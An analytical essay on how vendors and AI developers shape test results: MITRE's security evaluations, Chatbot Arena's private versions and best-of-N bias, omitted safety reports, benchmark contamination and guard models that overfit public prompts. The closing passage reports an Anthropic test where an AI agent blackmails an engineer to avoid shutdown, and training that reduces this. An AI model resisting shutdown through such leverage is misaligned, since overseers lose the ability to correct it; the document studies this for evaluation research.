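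Vendors volunteer for MITRE's security test. MITRE announces in advance which groups it will imitate, and vendors can adjust their products along the way, so Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) calls the test "a kind of open-book test". MITRE publishes detailed results but doesn't rank the products or give them an overall score.

After MITRE's 2023 test of security products, Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100%. The vendors were counting different things: a product might respond to an attack step with an alert that explains what is happening, or it might only record the step in a log. Counting both gives a higher figure than counting only the alerts. The average that year was 73%, so there were real differences between products, but a buyer who read only the press releases would have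 missed them.

SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reports that Allie Mellen of the research firm Forrester advised buyers not to trust claims of 100%. She said a vendor making such a claim was probably showing only the results that suited it, using settings that would be unrealistic for a company, or treating the exercise as a contest.

The settings became a serious problem in 2024. MITRE had added a lot of harmless activity to the test network to see whether products could tell it from an attack. According to Techzine, some vendors responded by setting their products to raise alerts about all kinds of harmless activity. This catches the attacks, but in a real company it would overwhelm security staff with false alarms. In remarks to CyberScoop that MITRE reposted, William Booth, who ran the evaluations, said some products had higher false-positive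 rates than detection rates.

MITRE also made mistakes that year. Some scores depended on whether the product had succeeded at an earlier step, so one missed alert could count as two failures. About two-thirds of the participants detected less than half of what they should have.

For 2025, MITRE put more weight on blocking attacks and on precise alerts. Vendors still advertised 100%, but the same figure described products that would be quite different to use. CrowdStrike and Sophos both had full detection coverage, but Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* found that CrowdStrike's product produced a handful of detections per scenario while Sophos's produced hundreds of alerts, some of them minor ones that a customer might never see. Sophos was also one of three vendors whose products blocked harmless activity in a test for false positives.

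### Why the vendors left

Techzine counted 30 participants in Enterprise in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew before the 2025 round.

Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks gave nearly identical reasons for withdrawing from MITRE's evaluations. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, wrote that leaving would let Microsoft focus on its internal security programme and on "delivering product innovation to our customers". SentinelOne wanted its engineers to work on "customer-focused initiatives", and Palo Alto Networks wanted to speed up "critical platform innovations". Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reports that Microsoft was still using its test result for promotion in December 2024.

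Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, agreed that taking part used up a lot of vendors' time, but thought MITRE might also have made the test too hard. He said MITRE tries to raise the difficulty every year and "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right". A yearly forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives had also lapsed. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike, which stayed in, gave a harsher explanation, saying the evaluations had become "vendor theater", with companies spending heavily on publicity and not on better security.

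Clancy's account deserves some weight because he was admitting a fault, but he also wanted the vendors back and so had reason to be polite about them. The public statements don't show whether a vendor feared a bad result or had decided that a good one was no longer worth the trouble.

The departures also made the results harder to interpret. The average in 2025 was close to 100%, which Techzine attributed partly to weaker vendors leaving. For example, if six of 19 products detect 95% of the attack steps and the other thirteen detect 40%, the average is 57%. If the thirteen leave, the average rises to 95% even though no product has improved. Weaker vendors leaving can't be the whole explanation, though, since the three best-known dropouts had all reported scores of 99% or 100% in earlier rounds.

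MITRE said it would revive the forum for 2026, and in February 2026 it set up an advisory council for the wider ATT&CK programme. Field Effect (2026), a company that monitors customers' networks, announced in May that it would take part in that year's evaluations, possibly in a separate round for managed services. MITRE does not appear to have published any Enterprise results for 2026 by early December.

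### Strict tests and willing vendors

A vendor thinking about a voluntary test has to weigh the value of a good result, *G*, against the damage from a bad one, *L*, and the cost of taking part, *c*. If its chance of doing well is *p*, joining is worthwhile when

$$pG - (1-p)L - c > 0$$

If *G* and *L* are both 10 and *c* is 2, the vendor should join only if *p*, its chance of doing well, is above 60%. A harder test lowers *p* and probably raises *c*, so it discourages vendors from joining unless passing becomes impressive enough for the rise in *G* to compensate.

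The tester can make the decision easier by promising not to name anybody who fails. This reduces *L* to zero, so the vendor in the example will now join if its chance of passing is above 20%. NSS did this in 2019, and AV-Comparatives does it too. Its *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) names nine certified products out of what it calls a "large number" of entrants. The rest get private feedback, which may well help them improve, but a buyer can't tell a product that failed from one that never entered.

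Buyers could also push vendors to take part by treating every absence as a failure. In the example, a vendor would then lose the same 10 by staying away as by getting a bad result, and it should take part if its chance of doing well is above 10%. That possibility didn't keep Microsoft, SentinelOne or Palo Alto Networks in MITRE's test. Absence is probably less damaging when several famous companies are absent together and vendors can point to other tests. In 2017, CrowdStrike told customers to ignore NSS and look at its results from AV-Comparatives and SE Labs, a British lab.

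Palo Alto Networks is one of the nine names on AV-Comparatives' list. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the company has also joined PIVOT, a new SE Labs programme, along with CrowdStrike, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom. In PIVOT, hackers employed by SE Labs imitate known criminal and state groups and carry each attack through to see how far it gets. Analysts from the research firms Forrester and Gartner will check the evidence before SE Labs publishes the results in January 2027.

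SE Labs first ran a private pilot with several of the same vendors and used their feedback. This was a sensible way to catch the kind of error that ruined the Falcon test, but it also let those vendors practice beforehand.

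## Have AI developers chosen which versions and results the public sees?

The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by how much people like their answers. It doesn't measure safety, but many of the companies that compete on it also publish safety results. They benefit from a high rank, and outsiders found a way to count how many versions each company had tried.

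### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer or a tie. The project began at UC Berkeley in 2023. By April 2025, people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores, according to the programmer Simon Willison in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025).

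Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair to those that happened to face strong opponents. LMArena, the group that runs the leaderboard, therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain, it gives each model a strength θ and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability

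$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}$$

The Arena score puts this strength on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{score}_i = 1000 + 400 \log_{10} \theta_i$$

A model that is 100 points ahead of another should win 64% of the votes between them, while one that is 10 points ahead should win about 51%.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, an experimental version of one of them, Maverick, was second on LMArena's leaderboard. Meta had not released that version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to the public. LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

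LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental Maverick's contests. The model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with a lot of emoticons. It dropped from second to fifth under style control, an LMArena setting that adjusts for features such as length and formatting.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clear that its high-ranking model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta had acknowledged using an "experimental chat version", and the model's name included the word "Experimental". As with Qihoo 360's antivirus, there was some disclosure, but readers could easily miss that they couldn't get the version that ranked highly.

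The fall from second to 32nd probably sounds worse than it was. The Decoder pointed out that score differences between models are often marginal and that Anthropic's popular Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked below some older systems.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate allegation that Meta had trained the models on test sets. He blamed the uneven quality users saw on early problems at the services running Llama 4. His explanation may have been true, but it doesn't explain why Meta entered a different model.

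Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The article also reports that LeCun had almost no involvement with the language models after the original Llama, so his remark is weak evidence about anything beyond the substitution that LMArena had already confirmed.

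### Twenty-seven private versions

Meta had also tested other versions on the Arena. LMArena let developers test unreleased models under code names, and a developer could then release one and leave the other scores unpublished.

Singh and colleagues combined several Arena datasets covering about 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they collected their own sample of contests from January to March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta and 10 to Google. Amazon had seven, according to The Decoder. The researchers found another 16 from Meta on the Arena's image leaderboard, and none from any academic lab.

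Asking a model who made it isn't a fully reliable way to identify its developer. Several models on Singh and colleagues' list identified themselves as ChatGPT, although the researchers attributed them to LMArena. These models appear to have been routers, which pass each prompt to another model. Singh and colleagues acknowledged that they may have misattributed some versions and invited developers to correct any errors. The NeurIPS abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still gives the figure of 27 but attributes the versions only to "one provider".

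Several of the researchers, including the first author, work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the Arena was showing Cohere's model to voters less often than its competitors' models. They disclose all this, and they have co-authors at universities and a nonprofit lab. Their conflict of interest is a reason to check their inferences from the count more carefully than the count itself.

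To see how much private testing could help, Cohere entered some models of its own. Two entries were the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names. They scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Cohere also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in its internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

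The error bars for the identical models were roughly 20 points in each direction, so their 17-point gap is ordinary noise. The error bars for the two different versions also overlap, but only slightly, and versions can differ even when their error bars overlap. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so one version probably was somewhat better at winning votes.

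### The gain from reporting the best of *N* scores

Suppose a developer has *N* equally good versions, each with a true score of μ. Because only a limited number of people have voted, each measured score includes a random error with standard deviation σ (the standard error). The developer publishes the highest score.

With two versions, the higher score is the average of the two plus half the gap between them:

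$$\max(X_1, X_2) = \frac{X_1 + X_2}{2} + \frac{|X_1 - X_2|}{2}$$

The average term is correct in expectation, so all of the bias comes from the gap. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the difference between the two scores has standard deviation σ√2, and its average size is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

Half of this is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. With a standard error of 10 points, the published score will be about 6 points too high on average.

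For any number of versions, the expected gain is σ multiplied by

$$m_N = N \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{N-1}\, dz$$

Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(*z*) is the probability of a value below *z*. The formula covers the case where one of the *N* versions lands at *z* and the others land below it. *m* is about 1.54 for ten versions and 2.00 for 27. With a standard error of 10 points, the expected gain is about 15 points for ten versions and 20 points for 27. Each version after the first few adds very little.

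A standard error of 10 points is realistic. Singh and colleagues show that the standard error is about 347/√*n* after *n* votes against evenly matched opponents, so it falls to 10 points after roughly 1,200 votes.

A 20-point gain is small in terms of quality, since a model with a true lead of that size would win only 53% of votes. But it can raise a model's rank considerably, because many models on the leaderboard have similar scores. Cohere's two identical entries, for example, were 17 points apart and had four models between them.

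A score based only on votes cast after the selection avoids this bias and will average μ, because the lucky errors that made one version the winner don't affect how later visitors vote. If the leaderboard pools old and new votes, the bias shrinks more slowly, in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. For example, with 27 equally good versions and 1,200 votes each, the winner's score starts out 20 points too high. With pooling, it will be 10 points too high after another 1,200 votes and 2 points too high after another 10,800.

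### Picking a version that really is better

Real versions of a model aren't all equally good, and this changes the picture quite a bit. Suppose their true scores also vary, with standard deviation τ. The winner's measured score will then exceed the average version's true score by about

$$m_N \sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

When a developer picks the highest-scoring of several versions, part of the winner's lead over the average version is real and the rest is luck. If τ is the standard deviation of the versions' true scores and σ is that of the measurement error, the real share is τ²/(τ² + σ²) on average. For example, if τ is 20 points, σ is 10 and there are 27 versions, the winner will score about 45 points above the average version. About 36 of those points are a true advantage, and the other 9 are luck that will disappear when the winner is scored again on fresh votes.

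Singh and colleagues call the whole amount selection bias and stress that it doesn't vanish however many people vote. "Bias" seems to me the wrong word for the part that remains, because the chosen version really wins more votes.

LMArena makes the same point in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is partly right, but voters may prefer a version for its length and emoticons, and the developer's best model for the Arena may not be its best for anything else. In the notation used earlier for Goodhart's law, choosing the version with the highest *s* favours a high *t* (whatever is specific to the test) as well as a high *q*.

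### LMArena's objection to the "100 points"

The first version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* put the benefit of private testing at 100 points or more, and The Decoder described a gain of around 100 points from ten entries as the result of controlled experiments. LMArena objected that the figure had nothing to do with the Arena. The researchers had drawn random numbers from a bell curve centred on 1200 and plotted the highest, so the size of the gain depended on how wide a curve they chose.

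LMArena was right about this. In a later version of the paper, Singh and colleagues simulate contests between models and get a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions. (A summary box in that version still gives the old figure of 100 points from ten.) Even the lower figure assumes that the versions' measured scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, by the formula above. Singh and colleagues didn't have the scores of Meta's 27 versions, so they couldn't check whether those scores varied that much.

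LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as more people vote. That is close to the 14 points that the formula gives for 50 equal versions. Singh and colleagues get 18 for the same case because they use a shortcut, σ√(2 ln *N*), which is an upper limit. The two sides roughly agree on the gain from luck, but disagree about how much developers gain from real differences between versions and whether anyone should object to that.

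LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many versions as the system had room for, that the policy had been public since March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in early 2025. It added that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, so developers cannot simply report their highest score.

Willison found this last point disappointing, because a developer can get almost the same effect by releasing whichever version scored highest. He wanted a footnote beside each top model with the number of versions the developer had tried and their scores. That request seems right, because the formula can correct for luck only if the reader knows *N*.

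### More versions also bring more data

A developer that tests many versions also sees more of the prompts that voters type. When Cohere went from testing one private version to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. These prompts are useful because voters repeat some of them. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps by training three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of their training data taken from the Arena (0%, 30% or 70%). They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%.

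On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The Arena data had made the model much better at Arena-style prompts but no better at exam questions. The improvement may still have been useful, since MMLU measures something quite different from writing an answer that people like.

LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so it can't show how people would vote. The researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena's rankings, but that was measured across models in general and might be weaker for a model trained on Arena data. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can raise a related score a lot, but not that Meta or anyone else used the data to raise their scores.

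### What developers put in their safety reports

The evidence on safety is less direct because outsiders can't use a public website to count a developer's private safety tests. Researchers can see what developers publish and identify what they omit, but they usually can't see the omitted results.

The largest count is in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), for which Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues read 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. They graded how much detail each gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 for nothing to 3 for a full account. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

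Part of this gap probably comes from the method. The researchers searched for third-party studies subject by subject, so a study of bias was scored only on bias, while a developer's report got a zero for every subject it skipped. The count also leaves out dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, which developers may well treat differently.

The trend within companies is more telling. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its early models, including Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vague mentions for its most recent one in the study. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Developers had shown that they could measure these things, so difficulty is a poor explanation for stopping. (It is a better one for privacy, where reliable methods are scarce.)

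Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies that worry about looking bad "just don't report anything". Another said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Ten anonymous interviews can't establish how common selective reporting is, but the interviewees were describing their own industry and had little to gain by inventing these accounts.

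Developers more often publish numbers on safety in general. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Seven published quantitative safety results, and six compared the results of different versions. None gave outsiders enough information to check that it was serving the model it had tested.

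A safety report can therefore start out accurate and stop applying later. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind it several times. Companies can also change the filters or hidden instructions around a model without changing its name. Abraham and Bucknall don't claim that anyone does this to mislead, but it affects a customer relying on an old safety report in the same way whatever the intent.

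A developer can at least make its report accurate on the day of release by testing the version it releases. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, noted in November 2025 that one company had done this in its final rounds of safety tests (*Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2025).

### Choosing the test as well as the result

A developer writing a system card chooses which tests to describe and often designs them too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests on chemical and biological weapons, observes that developers often present results from privately built tests with limited documentation. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some of the card's headline results depended on internal methods or on settings unavailable to the public. It also found that this was common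 among leading developers and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google did about contamination and comparisons between models.

Developers have decent reasons to keep a dangerous-capability test private, since publishing the questions could help somebody build a weapon and would let the next model train on them. But when the test is private, readers can't tell whether the developer picked it over others that gave worse results.

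Developers also choose whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off. Testing without safeguards shows what someone could do after getting around them, while testing with them shows what an ordinary user can do. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies must report both, and credits OpenAI with doing so for its o1 model. But OpenAI had not yet done this for o3, the model behind its Deep Research product. It had described the model as "medium" risk and promised a system card later, so for a while the public could not see the evidence for that rating.

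Selection is especially powerful when a report describes individual red-team exercises. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer from earlier, commissions five of them, and each has an even chance of finding a serious flaw in its chatbot. If the exercises are independent, the chance that at least one finds nothing is

$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 97\%$$

Larkspur could then truthfully write that an outside team had found no serious flaws. That claim would impress readers only if they didn't know about the other four exercises.

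### Late and missing reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, calling it its most capable model yet. In April, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google had still not published a safety report, despite promises it had made at a White House meeting in 2023 and an international summit in 2024. *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues* reported that Google published a technical report some weeks after the release, and that critics complained it had too little detail.

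The Future of Life Institute recorded that by July 2025 Google had a 17-page model card for Gemini 2.5, with eight pages on severe risks and half a page on tests by outsiders. Google had therefore done a fair amount of testing and could report it, but people who used the model in its first weeks didn't have the results. The institute's comparison also lists another developer's 22-page technical report, which had nothing on safety tests.

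OpenAI released two versions of GPT-5.4, Thinking and Pro, on 5 March 2026. Only Thinking got a system card, according to *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world at the time for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research and hacking. If so, OpenAI published safety results only for the weaker version.

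The LessWrong post's title is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. A missing system card doesn't show that OpenAI ran no tests on Pro. OpenAI may have tested Pro without publishing the results, or judged that the results for Thinking were close enough, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all since published or updated more complete safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and Europe. It also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits. Without a threshold set in advance, a developer can see a result before deciding whether it is acceptable.

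### Control over outside testers

A developer can also affect what outsiders publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's October 2026 assessment. Some review is hard to avoid when testers see trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but the reviewer works for the company that the findings might embarrass.

Readers at least knew about those redactions, so they could allow for the missing evidence. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests redacting only sensitive information that isn't central to the results, but the developer and the evaluator could easily disagree about what is central.

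Developers' terms of service can discourage uninvited tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies they studied either explicitly restricted benchmarking or banned some competitive uses in ways that might deter testers. CrowdStrike's licence had a similar ban on competitive analysis.

Developers can also exert a subtler form of control by limiting how long testers have. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving testers "just a few days" for evaluations that had previously taken weeks or months. This doesn't show that OpenAI wanted weaker tests, and competition alone could explain the hurry.

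Still, a short test favours the developer, whatever the motive. Suppose a team needs ten days on average to find a way around a model's safeguards, and is equally likely to succeed on any given day. It has about a 26% chance of finding one within three days and a 95% chance within thirty. A system card that reports "testers found no way around the safeguards" should therefore state how long they had, because the result is much weaker evidence after three days than after thirty.

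### Why silence doesn't look like bad news

In theory, readers could defeat selective reporting by assuming the worst about any score that isn't published. Suppose every developer runs the same safeguard test, everybody knows this, and nobody can fake a score. The developer with the best score will publish it. Readers will then expect lower scores from the developers that haven't published, so the best of those should publish too, and so on until only the developer with the worst score has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling.

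Unravelling depends on readers knowing that the test took place. If they don't, a silent developer may have done badly or may never have run the test. Treating all silence as failure would be unfair to developers who never ran it, so those with bad results can conceal them by saying nothing.

Some numbers show how well this works. Say that half of developers run a certain test, that every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and that readers know both facts but not who ran the test. Let *c* be the score that readers assume, on average, when a developer says nothing. Developers that scored above *c* will publish, and those below it will keep quiet. The silent group then consists of developers that never ran the test, whose average would have been 50, and developers that scored below *c*, whose average is *c*/2. So

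$$c = \frac{0.5 \times 50 + 0.5 \times \frac{c}{100} \times \frac{c}{2}}{0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{c}{100}}$$

which gives a *c* of about 41. A developer that scored 10 can say nothing, and even these well-informed readers will treat it as a 41. They can't reasonably be much harsher, because only 29% of the silent developers are hiding a result. If 90% of developers run the test, *c* falls to 24, and if all of them do, it falls to zero.

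Real readers know less than this, and often don't know which tests exist, let alone how many developers run them. Compiling everything developers publish doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for presenting published AI test results in a common format, can include only public results, and according to its documentation, the missing results probably differ systematically from the ones it has.

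Even without scores, a list of the tests a developer has run would discourage it from withholding results, because readers could see which ones were missing. *Expanding External Access* proposes something similar for outside evaluators. Even at its lowest level of access, the developer would tell evaluators about its internal test runs, including any that gave conflicting results.

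## Do AI systems score better on published safety tests than on unseen ones?

A developer that publishes every result can still mislead people if its system has learned the test. In two recent comparisons, most AI systems did worse on new safety prompts than on published ones, and a few did much worse. It is less clear how much of this gap comes from tuning to the published prompts, because the new prompts also differed in other ways.

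### How a public test gets into training

Copying test questions into training data is the most direct way to inflate scores on a published test. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. One dataset contained at least 49.5% of the test puzzles from ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which the Olmo team reports scores. The team has since fixed the error.

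Developers usually look for copies by searching for matching strings of text, which misses rewordings. In the data that Spiesberger and colleagues searched, every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one equivalent in different words. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents. (Some overlap is unavoidable. Plenty of people have written code to flatten a nested list, and a programmer who has done it before isn't cheating.)

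The researchers trained Olmo 3 on rewordings of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half it had never seen. Even when rewordings made up only about 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate the researchers estimated for real training data, scores on unseen problems rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related benchmark stayed flat, but this was a weak check because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on it. The results suggest a problem for any benchmark that publishes half its questions and hides the rest, since training on the published half can raise scores on the hidden half.

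Safety benchmarks often come with a training set in the same style. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) tested how this overlap affects guard models, which are separate models that check messages for harmful content. It trained one design on three public datasets, and each version did best on its own dataset's test. The version trained on ToxicChat had an F1 score, which penalises both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, of 83.7 out of 100 on ToxicChat's test. It scored 73.8 on WildGuardMix's test, where the version trained on WildGuardMix scored 88.9. Training on these datasets is legitimate, but a developer that reported only the matching test would lead customers to overestimate how well the guard performs elsewhere.

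A developer can also tune to a test without training on anything like it, by trying several checkpoints or settings and keeping whichever scores best. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard sorts messages into safe, controversial and unsafe. Its strict mode treats controversial messages as unsafe, and its loose mode treats them as safe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the largest version averages 90.0 on seven English benchmarks of harmful prompts, ahead of its rival PolyGuard at 87.0. But that average uses whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark. In one mode throughout, Qwen3Guard would average 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly behind PolyGuard.

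The report discloses this in a note under the table. The two modes exist because benchmarks disagree about what counts as harmful, but a customer has to pick a mode before knowing the right answers.

### From 91% to 34%

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggested that the model had overfitted to public benchmarks and that test prompts might have leaked into its training data.

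The public set had 500 harmless prompts and 800 harmful ones, though, while the new set had only 10 harmless prompts. A guard that lets nearly everything through will therefore score much better on the public set. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B accepted 97.3% of the harmless public prompts, which accounts for about 487 of its 664 correct answers on that set. The remaining 177 or so were harmful prompts it caught, or 22% of the 800. On the new set it caught about 19% of harmful prompts, a drop of about 3 points, while its overall accuracy fell by 26 points.

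The same calculation gives different results for the three strongest guards. The last two columns are estimates that assume each guard was equally accurate on old and new harmless prompts.

| Guard model | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
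| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

So Qwen3Guard's collapse is real, and much too large to be sampling error. The question is whether it shows overfitting or just harder prompts.

The new prompts were different from the public ones. A typical public prompt is an outright request for a script that hijacks someone's computer to mine cryptocurrency. In one of the new prompts, a person claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get into the vendor database. In another, the user asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many innocent people want to know. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another, but a guard that let that question through was arguably correct.

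Across all the guard models, the error rate on prompts with a business framing was 96.8%. When nearly every model fails, the prompts are probably hard or the labels are doubtful. Public prompts also varied a lot in difficulty. Error rates were between 9% and 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark, but 57% on tricks that users had tried on real chatbots in 2022 and 2023, even though those tricks had been public for years.

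Difficulty doesn't explain the reversed ranking as easily. Qwen3Guard was the best of the top three on harmful public prompts and the worst on harmful new ones, where it scored 14 points below Granite Guardian. On 135 prompts, that gap probably isn't just luck. One plausible explanation is that Qwen3Guard had learned to spot openly harmful wording. Alibaba generated many of its training prompts from keywords such as "TNT", and paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the guard wouldn't treat "make" as suspicious. This training was sensible, but it may also have taught the guard to look for the word "bomb". *Intent Laundering* (2026) found a similar dependence in chat models, which refused far fewer requests from two public sets once the openly harmful wording was removed.

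That would be overfitting to a style, and it could happen without any test prompt leaking. The "controversial" label might also explain part of the drop. A vaguely suspicious business request could easily get that label, and the score then depends on how the tester counts it. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination.

Young also proposes judging guards mainly by how little their accuracy falls on new prompts. An older Granite Guardian did best by that measure, falling from 56.2% to 49.7%, but a guard that guessed at random would do even better because its accuracy would not fall.

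### Matching the difficulty

A better comparison needs new questions that are as hard as the old ones. The template for this is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They suspected that AI models had seen the questions in GSM8k, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic, so they had people write 1,205 new problems with similar numbers of steps and answers of similar size.

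The researchers then checked how well the two sets matched in three ways. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Other people had 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could, and averaged 4.07 old ones or 4.36 new ones. Two AI models trained only on data from before GSM8k's publication scored about the same on both sets.

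The largest drop on the new problems was 8%. Most sizes and versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new set, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop. Zhang and colleagues doubted that Mistral had taken special care to keep test questions out of the training data for that model alone. They thought it more likely that a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic even if it has also seen the answers.

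We can't assume the same of safety tests, because better reasoning improves a model's arithmetic but doesn't necessarily make it better at refusing to help a poisoner.

The closest safety equivalent of GSM1k is *AIR-BENCH Live*, by Naphade and colleagues (2026). They rewrote the prompts of AIR-BENCH 2024, which tests whether models refuse requests that laws or company policies forbid, and had the same AI judge score 14 models on both sets. A refusal earned 1 point, an evasive answer half a point and full compliance nothing. For English prompts, the average score was 0.06 lower on the rewritten set. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 0.69 to 0.49 and Kimi K2 from 0.81 to 0.62, while Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose slightly.

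Naphade and colleagues modernised the prompts without trying to match their original difficulty. They made the harmful intent clearer, which should make a request easier to refuse, but also opened some prompts with an appeal to authority, which should make it harder. Llama 3 8B offers a rough check because Meta released it in April 2024, a few months before the original benchmark came out, so it can't have been trained on those prompts. Its score still fell by 0.09, more than the average, which suggests much of the general decline came from harder prompts. The drops of about 0.2 for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 are more suspicious, but these models may just be more likely to comply when a prompt appeals to authority.

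GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both sets because filters blocked every prompt before it reached the models. The benchmark therefore measured the filters rather than the models. It contains only requests that a model should refuse, so a filter that blocked every request, harmless or not, would also get a perfect score.

### Training on the test deliberately

Anthropic has run the most informative experiment, on its own models. In 2025 it published a test in which an AI agent at a fictional company can pursue its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios resembling this test and two similar ones.

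Training on examples in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave reduced the average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning in the examples, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit of other situations.

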